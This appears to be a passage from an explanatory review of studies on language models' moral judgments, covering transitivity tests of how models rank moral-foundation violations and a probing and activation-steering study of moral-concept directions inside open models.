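Their example is a military strike with three possible targets. Hitting target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, which violates emotional care. Hitting B would destroy an ally's tank, which violates loyalty, and hitting C would destroy a religious site, which violates sanctity (another name for purity). Suppose a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Each judgment may be defensible by itself, but no degrees of wrongness, w, can produce all three, because they would require

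w(A) > w(B) > w(C) > w(A)

Wasson and colleagues used the Moral Foundations Vignettes to compare seven principles, including physical care, fairness and loyalty, by asking models which of two violations was worse. They tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders. With five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, this made 60 sets of choices, each covering all 21 pairs. They switched reasoning off and read the probability of each answer from the model's first token.

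A model's choices can vary and still follow a ranking, so the researchers used three standards:

| Standard | What it requires | Sets that met it |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, loosely followed | The model picks the higher-ranked violation at least 50% of the time in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, firmly followed | The same, but at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | The model could be drawing each choice from several transitive rankings | 13 of 60 |

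For any three principles, a mixture must satisfy

p_xy + p_yz − p_xz ≤ 1

where p_xy is the probability of judging x worse than y. Every ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z, so p_xz can't be too low when the other two probabilities are high. If p_xy and p_yz are both 1 but p_xz is 0.5, the sum is 1.5 and no mixture of rankings can produce it. The mixture standard matters for pluralism, because a model that serves people with different values might reasonably hold several rankings instead of one.

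If each of the 21 preferences in a set went either way at random, only about one set in 400 would form a ranking and so meet the loose standard. The 36 sets that passed therefore show a lot of order, though the researchers stress how many failed. The test is also strict about near ties, since a tiny shift in one can make a whole set fail.

It is less clear whether this ranking comes from moral values. When the researchers swapped the order of the two vignettes, 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity gave a different ranking or broke transitivity in a different way. In one set, Grok ranked physical care first before the swap and second to last after it. If the principles always appeared in the same sequence, a preference for one position could produce a perfectly transitive ranking by itself. Transitivity is necessary for ranking values, as Wasson and colleagues say, but a process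 with no moral content can also satisfy it.

GPT-5.2 came closest to a stable ranking. It met the loose standard in 10 of 12 sets and the firm standard in 6. At three of the six levels of severity, its results stayed the same after the reversal.

Averaging each model's choices over severity and presentation order made the models look much more orderly. Four of the five then met both the loose standard and the mixture standard, and all four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, however, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set.

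| Probability of judging | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x worse than y | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| y worse than z | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| x worse than z | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

The model's answers form a cycle in both sets. In set 1, it usually judges x worse than y, y worse than z, and z worse than x. In set 2, the cycle runs in the other direction. Yet the average gives the simple ranking x, y, z, which the model followed in neither set.

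Physical care really did rank high on average, since it came first or second in 28 of the 36 sets that formed a ranking. But this may be partly due to the vignettes, because people had rated the physical-care violations as more serious than the loyalty violations at every level. Reasoning before answering might make the rankings more consistent, but this experiment did not test that.

### Moral concepts inside the model

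Answers alone may never show whether a model applies moral concepts or only repeats familiar phrases. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked instead at the internal activity of 14 open models. At each layer, a model represents a text as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these numbers over vignettes about one foundation, such as care, and subtracted the average for contrasting vignettes:

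v = (mean of h for care vignettes) − (mean of h for contrasting vignettes)

They scaled v to a length of 1 and treated it as the model's "care direction". They used it to score Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. A high score, v · h, means the model's activity h while processing a post points in the care direction.

Seven of the models were base models, trained to predict text before any instruction tuning. In all seven, the directions for all five foundations separated relevant posts from others better than chance. Instruction tuning made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B but made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. The concepts therefore seem to come from the original training text, although later training affects how the model represents them.

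The separation was often modest. The researchers required only that a relevant post outscore a comparison post more than 55% of the time, where chance is 50%, and they reported the layer with the largest separation. They take the five distinct directions as support for the theory that morality has several foundations, but they built each direction from vignettes already labelled with the theory's categories, so they were bound to look for those five.

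Yu and colleagues used activation steering to test whether the directions affect answers. They added or subtracted the directions while the models completed the MFQ-2. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose or fell steadily with the amount added or subtracted. Steering also affected answers to a questionnaire on Schwartz's values and a question about political ideology. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the directions can influence a model's answers.

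In the simplest version of the memorisation account, the model only matches whole items to stored verdicts. There would be no reason for such a model to have a direction that also picks out care in unfamiliar Reddit posts, so finding one counts against this version.

Still, having a concept is different from being committed to the value. A novelist needs to understand loyalty to write a convincing traitor, and a model needs a representation of cruelty to condemn it, describe it or play a cruel character. Freire and colleagues make the related point that researchers may be able to decode information from a model even if the model doesn't use it robustly or appropriately. Yu and colleagues' intervention partly addresses this concern, but they measured its effects on questionnaire answers, and strengthening a loyalty concept unsurprisingly increases agreement with statements about loyalty.

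A commitment to care would affect what a model does when care conflicts with another value, including when nobody mentions morality. Researchers could test for this by suppressing the care direction while a model answers ordinary requests for advice. If the advice then gave less weight to people's suffering but stayed just as accurate and fluent, that would be evidence that the model normally uses the concept of care to decide what to recommend.
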